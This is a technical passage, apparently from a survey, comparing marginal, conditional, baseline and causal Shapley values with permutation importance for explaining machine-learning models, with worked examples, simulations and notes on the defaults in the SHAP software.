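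Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on a model that predicts how diabetes will progress, using ten measurements on each of 442 patients. The model is linear, with non-zero coefficients only for body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The model does not use the other seven inputs, yet all seven received non-zero conditional scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten inputs identical scores. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose this.

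The equal scores come from poor estimates of the conditional distribution, not from conditional removal itself. Every value in the normal example above is also unique, yet the exact calculation gives 0.325 and 0.675. Better estimates would correct the equal scores, but unused inputs would still get credit because that follows from the definition.

Nor would they fix the signs. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model f = 100·x + y and three equally common rows:

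| Row (x, y) | Output | Conditional score of y | Marginal score of y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 100 | 16.1 | −0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | −7.9 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −8.2 | 0.33 |

From the first row to the second, y and the output both rise, but the conditional score of y falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This is because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected output. Someone who read the scores as effects would conclude that a higher y lowers the model's output.

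Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline removal, which always gives zero to inputs the model doesn't use. It also lets the analyst choose the comparison. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so the analyst might choose a baseline of the same age, which gives age an attribution of zero. But the attributions then depend on the analyst's choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, illustrate this with f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0) the inputs get half each, and against (1, 0) x2 gets everything. When no single row is an obvious choice, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many, which is marginal removal again.

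### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a property of a person and the number entered into the model. The two are normally equal, but a bank clerk could type in a different balance without any money moving. The inputs cause the output in this narrow sense, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer.

Now suppose we want the effect of setting income to $50,000. We shouldn't look only at people who earn $50,000, because they also differ from others in their balances, and we would credit income with the effect of balance. Instead we set the income and let the other inputs vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference,

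E[ f | do(XS = xS) ] = E[ f(xS, X−S) ],

where "do" means that someone sets the inputs instead of observing them. The right-hand side is marginal removal. No knowledge of how incomes and balances affect each other is needed, because the argument is only about the program.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional expectations. Because these were hard to compute, they assumed that inputs are independent and used marginal expectations as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectations are themselves the right quantity, and they warn against trying to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional expectations more closely.

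Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional SHAP values on a logistic regression they trained to predict which borrowers would default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of SHAP value, then replaced up to ten in that order, one at a time, with the population average. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking led them to replace some inputs that the model barely used.

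The result is close to a mathematical certainty because, as Chen and colleagues note, the marginal score of an input in a linear model is the change in output from replacing that input with its average. The test confirms that marginal scores measure this change in the formula's output, but it doesn't show that they are good advice for applicants. An applicant who takes a better-paid job will probably also end up with a larger balance, which the test holds fixed.

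### The case for conditional removal

Critics of marginal removal usually object that it runs the model on rows that could not exist. According to Heskes and colleagues, Aas, Jullum and Løland argued in 2019 that this can make explanations wrong when inputs are highly correlated, and developed ways to estimate the conditional distributions instead.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues make the fullest case for conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). One test used an outlier detector, where an outlier was a row in which five of 20 inputs disagreed with the rest. Marginal removal mixes values from different rows, so it creates such disagreements itself. It failed to rank the five responsible inputs highest in a quarter to two thirds of cases, depending on the noise in the data. Conditional removal failed far less often.

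Their deeper argument is that a formula can be an accident. Suppose x2 is always an exact copy of x1. Then these three models give the same output on every row that will ever occur:

| Model | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x2 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 5·x1 − 4·x2 | 5 and −4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Both inputs average zero. Marginal scores differ because they depend on each formula's output when x1 and x2 have different values, which never happens. Conditional scores depend only on outputs for rows that occur, so two models with the same outputs on those rows always get identical explanations.

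This makes marginal scores easy to manipulate. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero. The conditional scores of the two models were similar. An auditor who checked only the marginal score would have approved a model that treated men and women almost exactly as before.

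Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake. If a model obeys a rule against using sex, a conditional score may still suggest that it uses sex. Both worries are justified. Like a Shapley effect, a conditional score doesn't show whether a model reconstructs sex from other inputs or uses, say, hours worked, which happen to differ between men and women. An auditor who finds a high conditional score and a zero marginal score still has to investigate which of these the model does.

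If f gives the true probability of the outcome for every row, then the conditional v(S) is the true probability given only the inputs in S, so conditional scores describe the data instead of any particular model. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They refitted the forest on all 1,024 subsets of the inputs and computed Shapley values from the accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest, which required no refitting.

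The main drawback of conditional explanations is that they are hard to compute, because conditional removal needs the distribution of the removed inputs given the known ones, for every subset of inputs. Frye and colleagues propose training either a generative model to fill in the removed inputs or a second model to predict the output of f directly from incomplete rows. Either way, the explanation of f depends on the quality of the additional model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) shows how to put confidence intervals around population-wide conditional scores, but the intervals can centre on the wrong value if the analyst assumes the wrong form of dependence among the inputs.

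### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think neither side is right in general. They call marginal scores "true to the model" because these credit only inputs that the formula uses, and conditional scores "true to the data" because these spread credit among inputs that carry the same information.

Health records of 25,535 Americans illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional scores. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input to the model but was included in the explanation. Its marginal score was zero, but its conditional scores were not, because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. The conditional scores of the other inputs were smaller because some of their credit went to body mass index.

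Chen and colleagues used the loan data as an example of when to use marginal scores. Their example for conditional scores was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. A biologist doing this search cares about the genes, not the fitted model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random, and defined an artificial drug response as their sum plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few from any group of correlated inputs. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores.

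Replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a relative that shares coefficients among correlated inputs, worked about as well as switching to conditional scores. Marginal scores also identified more of the true genes with the elastic net than with the Lasso. Estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

That weakens the case for conditional scores in this application. Their advantage came from crediting every gene correlated with a useful one, which made up for the many true genes the Lasso had dropped. The experiment is also not evidence that conditional scores identify causes. In the example with f = x1, the same spreading of credit put the irrelevant input first.

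Still, the distinction is a good one, and it explains why the argument has lasted so long. Both sides can produce examples in which the other's scores look absurd, because each example depends on an unstated choice between the two questions.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues offer a third answer. They agree with Janzing and colleagues that removal should involve intervention, but they want the intervention to take place in the world and not just in the computer. If someone changes the season, the temperature changes too, and a model that uses temperature will give a different output. The value function is

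v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(XS = xS) ],

where setting the inputs in S also changes whatever they cause.

What this gives for f = x1 at (1, 1.5) depends on why the two inputs are correlated:

| Source of the correlation | v(x2) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x2 causes x1 | 1.35 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| x1 causes x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 1.35 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

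If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1.5 raises x1 to 1.35 on average, so x2 deserves credit for an indirect effect, but if x1 causes x2, changing x2 doesn't affect x1. All four cases have the same joint distribution, so in every row marginal removal gives 1 and 0 and conditional removal gives 0.325 and 0.675. On this view, each method is right in two of the four cases.

Heskes and colleagues computed marginal and causal scores for a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. The marginal scores were similar for the two days and attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal scores attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and differed between the two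 days.

The explanation does seem more natural, but Heskes and colleagues support it with psychological theories about how people explain events and leave user studies for future work.

The method requires causal knowledge that the data can't supply. An analyst has to provide at least a partial causal order of the inputs and decide whether inputs with the same place in the order are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. For the bicycles, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, then season, then the weather variables, and assumed that the weather variables affect one another. Like conditional scores, causal scores also require estimates of conditional distributions, which add to the computation. Heskes and colleagues made these estimates by assuming that the inputs are jointly normal.

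Frye, Feige and Rowat had earlier proposed an alternative that keeps only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1, this gives 1.35 to x2 and −0.35 to x1, so the root cause gets all the credit for its indirect effect. Heskes and colleagues show that such scores can be unstable. For the XOR of two independent fair coins, each coin gets 0.25 when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first coin comes before the second, the first coin's score drops to 0 and the second's rises to 0.5, even if the first has no causal effect on the second.

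Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, compares random, conditional and causal replacements and finds that none is more broadly applicable than the others. Lu then sets causal replacements aside because the causal structure is hard to obtain. Lu calls causal removal "interventional", but most software uses that word for marginal removal.

### What the software does by default

SHAP is also the name of the Python package that most people use to compute these scores. Its default method for removing an input depends on the type of model and on what the user passes in.

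For tree-based models, SHAP's TreeExplainer has the default setting "auto", according to its documentation. With this setting, it uses marginal removal if the user supplies a background sample and a method called "tree_path_dependent" otherwise. This default dates from version 0.47 (March 2025), and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no change to it up to version 0.52 (May 2026). According to the documentation, Gnasso's statement that recent releases default to marginal removal therefore holds only when there is a background sample.

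The path-dependent method sends a row down each tree. At a split on a known input, it follows the row's value. At a split on a removed input, it takes both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. This differs from conditional removal, though people sometimes confuse the two because the method uses the training data. For example, if a tree splits only on x1, the path-dependent method gives x2 a score of zero, however strongly the two inputs are correlated. In the LSD example, Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent scores roughly followed the marginal ones, with extra credit for the most predictive input, because trees tend to split on that input first.

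For other models, SHAP's general-purpose KernelExplainer fills in removed inputs from the background data, which is marginal removal. If the background is a single row, this becomes baseline removal. SHAP's LinearExplainer offers marginal removal through its "Independent" and "Partition" options and conditional removal through its "Impute" option. Its documentation describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", using the words of Chen and colleagues.

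Other packages use different methods. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, defaults to the path-dependent method. According to RDocumentation, the kernelshap package for R inserts the known values into the background rows and averages the predictions, so it is marginal. Two analysts using default settings could therefore get different rankings for the same prediction of the same forest because only one of them passed in a background sample.

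Recent reviews don't favor one kind of explanation over the others. Gnasso calls the choice "not a settled matter" and treats marginal and conditional scores as estimates of two different quantities. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They recommend that anyone who publishes a ranking also publish its assumptions, including the value function and the reference data.

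## How correlated training data affect the fitted model and its permutation scores

In the linear examples with correlated inputs, permutation importance depended only on each input's coefficient and spread, so correlation did not change it. That result assumes a fixed f, but f usually comes from training on the same correlated data. Training divides an effect among inputs that carry the same information, which lowers their scores. Shuffling also creates combinations of values that were missing from the training data, so the model's outputs for them are poorly constrained. In random forests, these outputs tend to raise the scores of correlated inputs.

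### Fitting divides an effect among correlated inputs

Gregorutti and colleagues derive the division for a linear model. In an example with three inputs, each has mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs x1 and x2 each have covariance 0.6 with the target y, and x3 has covariance 0.4 with y. The correlation between x1 and x2 is c, and x3 is independent of both.

The best linear fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input. The covariance of x1 with the predictions must therefore equal its covariance with y:

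b1 + c·b2 = 0.6.

By symmetry b1 = b2, so both coefficients are 0.6/(1 + c). The coefficient of x3 is always 0.4. Permutation importance is twice the squared coefficient here, which gives

permutation importance of x1 = 2 × [0.6/(1 + c)]²

permutation importance of x3 = 2 × 0.4² = 0.32.

| c | Coefficient of x1 | Importance of x1 | Importance of x3 | x1 and x2 shuffled together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
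| 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The inputs tie at c = 0.5, where 0.6/(1 + c) = 0.4. Above that, x3 ranks first, although x1 alone still predicts y better than x3 alone. The last column gives the score when each row receives both x1 and x2 from the same other row. At c = 0.9, the pair's score is more than twice that of x3, so the low individual scores don't mean the pair is unimportant.

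Importance scores fall further when more inputs are positively correlated. With p inputs that all have correlation c with each other, each coefficient is 0.6/(1 − c + pc). At c = 0.9, each input scores 0.034 in a group of five and 0.009 in a group of ten. With only x1 and x2, a negative correlation of c = −0.5 doubles the coefficient to 1.2 and raises the importance to 2.88, because the two inputs tend to offset each other and accurate prediction requires both.

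This matters most when an analyst uses the scores to discard inputs. Gregorutti and colleagues give an example with two inputs that have covariance 0.7 with the target and correlation 0.9 with each other, plus four independent inputs with covariance 0.6. The formula gives a score of 0.27 for each of the pair and 0.72 for each of the four, so a single ranking puts the pair last even though they are the best individual predictors. If the analyst instead drops the lowest-ranked input, refits and recomputes the scores each time, one of the pair is eventually dropped, and the other's score rises to 0.98, the highest of those remaining. This procedure requires fitting a new forest at every step.

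*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing all inputs correlated with a given input before scoring it. This stops them from masking its importance, but its score may then include their effects. If y = x1 + 0.5·x3 and an irrelevant input x2 has correlation 0.9 with x1, a linear model fitted without x1 gives x2 a coefficient of 0.9. The permutation importance of x2 would then be 1.62, compared with 0.5 for x3.

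### Combinations that the model never saw

Shuffling one column can produce impossible rows. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes models that classify flashes of light in the atmosphere. One input, density, is computed from the brightness, width and length of the flash. After an analyst shuffles brightness, the density in each row no longer matches its brightness, width and length.

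Hooker and Mentch tested how much this affects the scores in the ten-input simulation mentioned earlier, and extended the work with a third author in Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. They generated data from

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

Each input was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. All inputs were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. Each setting had 50 simulated data sets of 2,000 rows. A linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units were fitted to each data set.

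With no correlation, all three models ranked the inputs by their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear model's ranking didn't change.

In a second simulation, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, which should rank them below x3, x4 and x5. With few rows, the pair ranked above those inputs even when the correlation was weak. This error disappeared with more rows if the correlation was weak, but if it was strong, the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

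Two later studies reused the design. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (Liang, Jemielita and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 data sets per setting and again found that random forests inflated the ranks of the correlated pair. Even when the coefficient of x1 was zero, the forest ranked x1 too high once the correlation reached 0.5. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) found inflation only in the forest. The neural network explained about 99% of the variance on new data, and its scores for x1 and x2 stayed close to those for independent inputs.

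Whether the inflated scores are wrong depends on what they are used for. Hooker and colleagues treat them as biased estimates of how much each input matters in the true relationship. An auditor who only wants to describe f could defend the scores, since the predictions on shuffled rows are real outputs of f, but much of the score would then reflect outputs for rows that will never occur.

### What happens inside a tree

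A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average target of the training rows in each box. Hooker and colleagues explain the inflation with an example in which y equals x1 plus a little noise, and x2 is irrelevant to y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1.

Suppose a tree first splits on x2 at 0.5 and then only on x1. Such trees are common in a forest, because the algorithm considers a random selection of inputs at each split, and x2 is a good substitute when x1 isn't among them. If a row has x1 = x2 = 0.1 and shuffling changes x2 to 0.9, the true answer is still 0.1, but the row now goes to the side of the tree where x2 is above 0.5. Few training rows on that side have a small x1. If the smallest is 0.3, the tree predicts about 0.3. Changing an irrelevant input has tripled the prediction, so x2 gets a positive score. With independent inputs, that side would also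 contain rows with x1 near 0.1, and the prediction would hardly change.

This explains the score of an irrelevant input, but Hooker and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why the scores of x1 and x2 both rise when the two inputs have equal effects. To explain that, they add that trees split more often on positively correlated inputs. Averaging within boxes flattens the effect of every input, but less so for inputs that get more splits.

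*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) proves that correlation between inputs can affect which one a tree splits on first. In its example, y = x1 + x2 + a·x3 and all inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. x3 is independent, while x1 and x2 always fall in the same half of their range. Splitting on x1 at 0.5 therefore also separates the low values of x2 from the high ones, so the average of y differs by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 between the two sides and the variance falls by 1/4. Splitting on x3 at 0.5 gives a difference of a/2 and reduces the variance by a²/16. The tree splits on x3 first only if |a| > 2, meaning that x3's coefficient must be more than twice as large as x1's.

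Scornet's analysis also shows how arbitrarily a single tree can divide importance between x1 and x2. It uses impurity importance, which adds up the variance reductions from all splits on an input. If the inputs are otherwise independent within each half, x1 scores 0.27 and x2 scores 0.02 in a tree that splits on x1 first, and the scores are reversed in a tree that splits on x2 first. Averaging over many varied trees evens out the scores.

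Hooker and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on data from the same y = x1 example. The networks' predictions were similar where there was training data and differed more the farther the inputs were from it. Random fluctuations in regions without training data change the predictions for shuffled rows, which raises the permutation scores.

### When division or extrapolation dominates

Published simulations disagree about whether correlation lowers or raises permutation importance, partly because they hold different quantities fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each input's covariance with y, while Hooker and colleagues fix the coefficients. In the second design, the covariance of x1 with y nearly doubles as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, but a correct fit still gives x1 a coefficient of 1. The design therefore can't show correlated inputs dividing importance between them, only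 correlation inflating their permutation scores.

Gregorutti and colleagues also computed permutation importance from fitted random forests, with two inputs that each had covariance 0.7 with the target. Averaged over 100 simulations, the scores followed their formula, which falls from 0.98 at c = 0 to about 0.25 as c approaches 1. Any inflation of the scores in these forests was small compared with the reduction from dividing importance between the two inputs.

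Division should also outweigh extrapolation for large groups of correlated inputs, since each coefficient approaches zero as the group grows, and for linear models, where extrapolation doesn't inflate the scores. Extrapolation matters more when a flexible model is trained on few rows and the correlated group is small, with strong correlations and a substantial effect for each input. An analyst with one data set sees only the net result, so a moderate score for a correlated input could mean that the input has a small effect and extrapolation has inflated its score, or that it has a large effect shared with another input.

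### Shuffling only among similar rows

Conditional shuffling replaces x1 with a value that is plausible given the other inputs, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. One method sorts the rows into bins by the values of the inputs correlated with x1, then shuffles x1 within each bin. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* points out that this works poorly with many correlated inputs, because the bins must be wide to contain enough rows, and wide bins still produce unrealistic combinations.

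Borgonovo and colleagues use a method without bins. It uses ranks to convert each input to a normal scale, then predicts x1 from the other inputs. It shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the results to the original scale. If the inputs are jointly normal on the converted scale, the new rows have exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

They tried it on the Boston housing data, which has 13 inputs and 506 rows. Their regression included products of pairs of inputs and explained about 92% of the variance on test data. The permutation importance of ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, was about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so after shuffling ZN, the model did worse than guessing the average value for every house. With their restricted shuffling, ZN's score dropped to 0.72, and highway access and property tax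 ranked highest. The scores for a random forest on the same data changed much less, since it can only predict averages of house values in its training data.

Conditional shuffling has a drawback even when it works perfectly. It gives an input a score of about twice its total index, which falls as the input becomes more correlated with others. For the true formula in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, ordinary shuffling gives x1 a score of 0.167 at any correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that conditional shuffling lowers this to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. Since x7 is independent of the other inputs, it scores 0.042 under both methods. Conditional shuffling therefore ranks x1 below x7, although x1 has twice the coefficient.

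Hooker and colleagues still recommend conditional methods over ordinary shuffling. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes such underestimation as no less serious than extrapolation. This criticism is correct if the aim is to recover the coefficients, but the score should be low if the goal is to measure what x1 adds to the other inputs.

Liang and colleagues studied knockoffs, artificial copies of the inputs that keep the correlations between different inputs but should resemble their originals as little as possible. For two inputs with correlation r, they proved that the copy of x1 can be uncorrelated with x1 only if r is at most 0.5. For larger r, the correlation between x1 and its copy is 2r − 1. They considered this a failure of the knockoff construction and found that the ranks of x1 and x2 dropped when r exceeded 0.5.

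But any replacement that preserves the dependence between features causes a similar drop. At r = 0.9, the knockoff has correlation 0.8 with x1, while a fresh draw from the exact conditional distribution has correlation r² = 0.81. In a linear model with a coefficient of 1, the resulting scores are 0.40 and 0.38. The scores differ more at r = 0.5, where they are 2 and 1.5.

### Refitting without the input

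In their ten-input simulation, Hooker and colleagues compared LOCO, which refits the model without the input being scored, with three other remedies: conditional replacement, shuffling a column and then refitting, and conditional replacement followed by refitting. All four ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation. They also all ranked x1 and x2 lower when these two were correlated, so refitting has the same drawback as conditional replacement.

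The most reliable check that Hooker and colleagues know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then refit the model. With 14 inputs, this requires fitting 14 extra models for the single inputs and 91 for the pairs.

Refitting after an ordinary shuffle can also distort significance tests. In a simulation, Hooker and colleagues added noise inputs to ten original ones. Each noise input had correlation 0.7 with one of the ten but gave no further information about y. A test at the 5% level should flag the added inputs as important in about 5% of runs, but with shuffled columns the rate was often far higher, especially when there were many noise inputs. Shuffling had broken the noise inputs' links with the original ten as well as with y, and a forest can lose accuracy just from losing the links between inputs. Conditional replacements brought the rate back to about 5%. Hooker and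 colleagues therefore favour combining conditional replacements with refitting, which requires both a model of the inputs and a new prediction model.

They also applied refitting to hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high on the forest's ordinary permutation score, but low when they shuffled it and refitted the forest. The data also include a "feels like" temperature, which could replace temperature in a refitted model even if the original forest relied heavily on temperature, so the lower ranking doesn't prove that extrapolation had inflated the first score.

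### Restricting the form of the model

An additive model, g1(x1) + ... + gd(xd), doesn't extrapolate when an analyst shuffles a column, because each term depends on only one feature and every shuffled value of that feature comes from the data. This is why the linear model kept the correct ranking in the simulations.

A model that is linear in its coefficients can still extrapolate poorly. The Boston regression was linear in its coefficients, but it extrapolated worse than the forest because it included products of inputs.

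An additive model can't represent interactions, so it would be useless for a task like classifying the poker hands mentioned earlier. Correlation also makes the individual coefficients less precise. In a linear regression on two inputs with correlation r, the sampling variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is about 5 at r = 0.9. Correlated inputs also still divide effects among themselves, as Gregorutti and colleagues derived for additive models.

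Accumulated local effects keep the flexible model but move each input only a short distance from its observed value, then add up the resulting changes in the prediction over the input's range. For a linear model, the score in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* is βj²σj² at any correlation, so it avoids both extrapolation and the drop caused by conditioning. However, the results can depend on how the score is computed. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from local effects and tested them on the ten-input formula. One gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5. The other was far from the values it was meant to estimate and changed with the number of steps.

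### Extrapolation in marginal Shapley values

Marginal removal in SHAP creates unrealistic rows the same way shuffling does. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars. Its SHAP score for property tax was 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that score was about −1,000, or minus one million dollars.

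The problem can arise without any absurd predictions. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, studies a line that changes slope at zero. One version is

f = x1 + x1·x2,

where x1 is standard normal, and x2 is 1 if x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope is 1 below zero and 2 above it. A tree with enough splits can match this function as closely as we like on all possible rows. But marginal removal also needs outputs for impossible rows, such as x1 = 0.5 with x2 = 0. The formula gives 0.5 there. A tree that splits on x2 first gives about 0, the highest value it has seen on that side.

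The following scores explain the prediction at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1. In every case f is 1 and the average output is 0.40.

| Fitted model | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The formula | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| A tree that splits on x2 first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| A tree that splits only on x1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The ranking reverses between the formula and the first tree, although the models make the same prediction for every observation that could occur. In the last section, marginal scores differed between formulas chosen to agree on the data. Here the difference comes from an ordinary choice of learning method, or even from which split a tree makes first.

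Rozenfeld's remedy is to fill in removed inputs using only rows with the same value of a strongly correlated input. In a French data set of about 680,000 motor insurance policies, a driver's age is closely related to the bonus-malus level, which rises with past claims. Few drivers under 24 have had time to reach the best levels, so Rozenfeld compared drivers only with others of the same age. Among drivers with levels near 50, the best possible, the new scores for bonus-malus level depended on age, while the ordinary scores hardly did.

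This comparison gives no score for age, because age no longer varies. Rozenfeld gives age a score by attributing the differences between age groups to age, on the causal assumption that age affects the bonus-malus level and not the reverse. The method also needs enough rows at each age.

### Removed pixels and words

Image explanations usually rank pixels or small patches by their effect on a classifier. To check a ranking, researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels first and record how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. A neural network needs a value for every pixel, so "deleting" a pixel means replacing its value. Because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, this can produce unrealistic images, such as a face with a black square in the middle, just as shuffling a feature's values can produce unrealistic rows in a table.

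*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tests four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. The images are scaled so that brightness has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first two methods replace patches with black (−10) or white (+10), both outside the range of the test images. The third uses the lowest brightness in each image. The fourth excludes the patch from the network's attention computation, so it needs no replacement value. The study records confidence after every 5% of the image has been removed, and reports the first 30% separately because it contains the regions ranked most important.

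The choice of replacement value can reverse a ranking even in a linear model. Suppose pixel A has coefficient 1 and brightness 3, and pixel B has coefficient 1.2 and brightness 0. Replacing each brightness with −10 changes the output by 13 for A and 12 for B, so A ranks first. Replacing each with +10 changes it by 7 for A and 12 for B, so B ranks first. In a deep network, values this extreme also cause extrapolation.

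Several recent papers on image explanations discuss the problem. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a deletion score depends jointly on the replacement image, the masking method and the step size. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) states that every choice of perturbation introduces some bias, and treats its scores as valid only for the procedure it used. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates explanations on 1,000 images with two kinds of perturbation and measures how the scores differ between them.

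*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) instead fills the deleted parts of an image with realistic content from an inpainting model. This is the image version of conditional removal and has similar drawbacks. It requires a second model, and if that model can reconstruct a deleted eye from the rest of the face, deleting the eye will barely change the prediction. In a user study, the resulting ranking of explanation methods agreed better with human preferences than rankings from deletion or blurring. This is evidence that the highly ranked explanations look convincing to people, but people can also prefer an explanation that describes the network inaccurately.

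The same choice arises with text. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "good" leaves a fragment that a classifier may rarely have seen in training. A language model could fill the gap with a likely word, but if that word were "great", the prediction might not change and "good" would seem unimportant.

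## How explanations of trained models change with the comparison group, subgroup and period

Marginal SHAP fills in removed inputs from a background sample, so whoever computes the scores must choose whose data to use. Suppose a lender's model, f = x1 AND x2, approves a loan only if the applicant has a permanent job (x1 = 1) and a clean repayment record (x2 = 1). We want to explain the approval of an applicant who meets both conditions.

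First compare the applicant with a group in which 10% have permanent jobs and 90% have clean records, independently of each other. The average output in this group is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If we keep only the applicant's job and take the record from a random member of the group, the expected output is 0.9. If we keep only the record, it is 0.1. The scores are therefore

score of x1 = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.1)] = 0.855

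score of x2 = ½ × [(0.1 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.055.

In a group where 90% have permanent jobs and 10% have clean records, the two scores swap. The rarer condition ranks first, as it does in the variance shares of this rule.

Computing the baseline scores against each member of the group and then averaging them gives the same numbers. In the first group, x1 gets all the credit against the 81% who lack only the job and half the credit against the 9% who lack both, so its average score is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855.

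Both rankings are correct, because each explains why this applicant got a loan when most people in a different comparison group would not. If the lender pooled the two groups in equal numbers, both inputs would score 0.455, which describes neither comparison well.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that credit lending has no clear criteria for choosing the comparison data, and that the choice can change a SHAP explanation even if the model's decisions stay the same. Comparison data that over-represents some kinds of people can distort an explanation even when the calculation is correct.

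*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compared two background datasets for a model that predicts patients' deaths, one with 8.8% of patients in the rarer class and the other with 50%. The ranking of inputs changed somewhat, but the most and least important mostly kept their places. Balancing the background also removed most of the scores that went against the general trend, such as one that conflicted with the tendency of old age to raise predicted risk. The paper counts this as an improvement. However, balancing changes the comparison group from an ordinary mix of patients to one where half belong to the rarer class, so the new scores aren't simply better estimates of the original ones.

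### Noise from small background samples

After choosing a population, analysts usually draw a small sample from it as the background to save time. For the AND rule, the score of x1 minus the score of x2 equals the share of the background with clean records minus the share with permanent jobs. Suppose these shares are 50% and 45% in the population, so x1 ranks first by 0.05. With a random background of 100 people, x2 would rank first about 22% of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time with 1,600 people.

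Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured this kind of noise on the intensive-care records in MIMIC-III. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 admissions to predict whether a patient will die, then explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and compared the resulting global rankings of 21 inputs.

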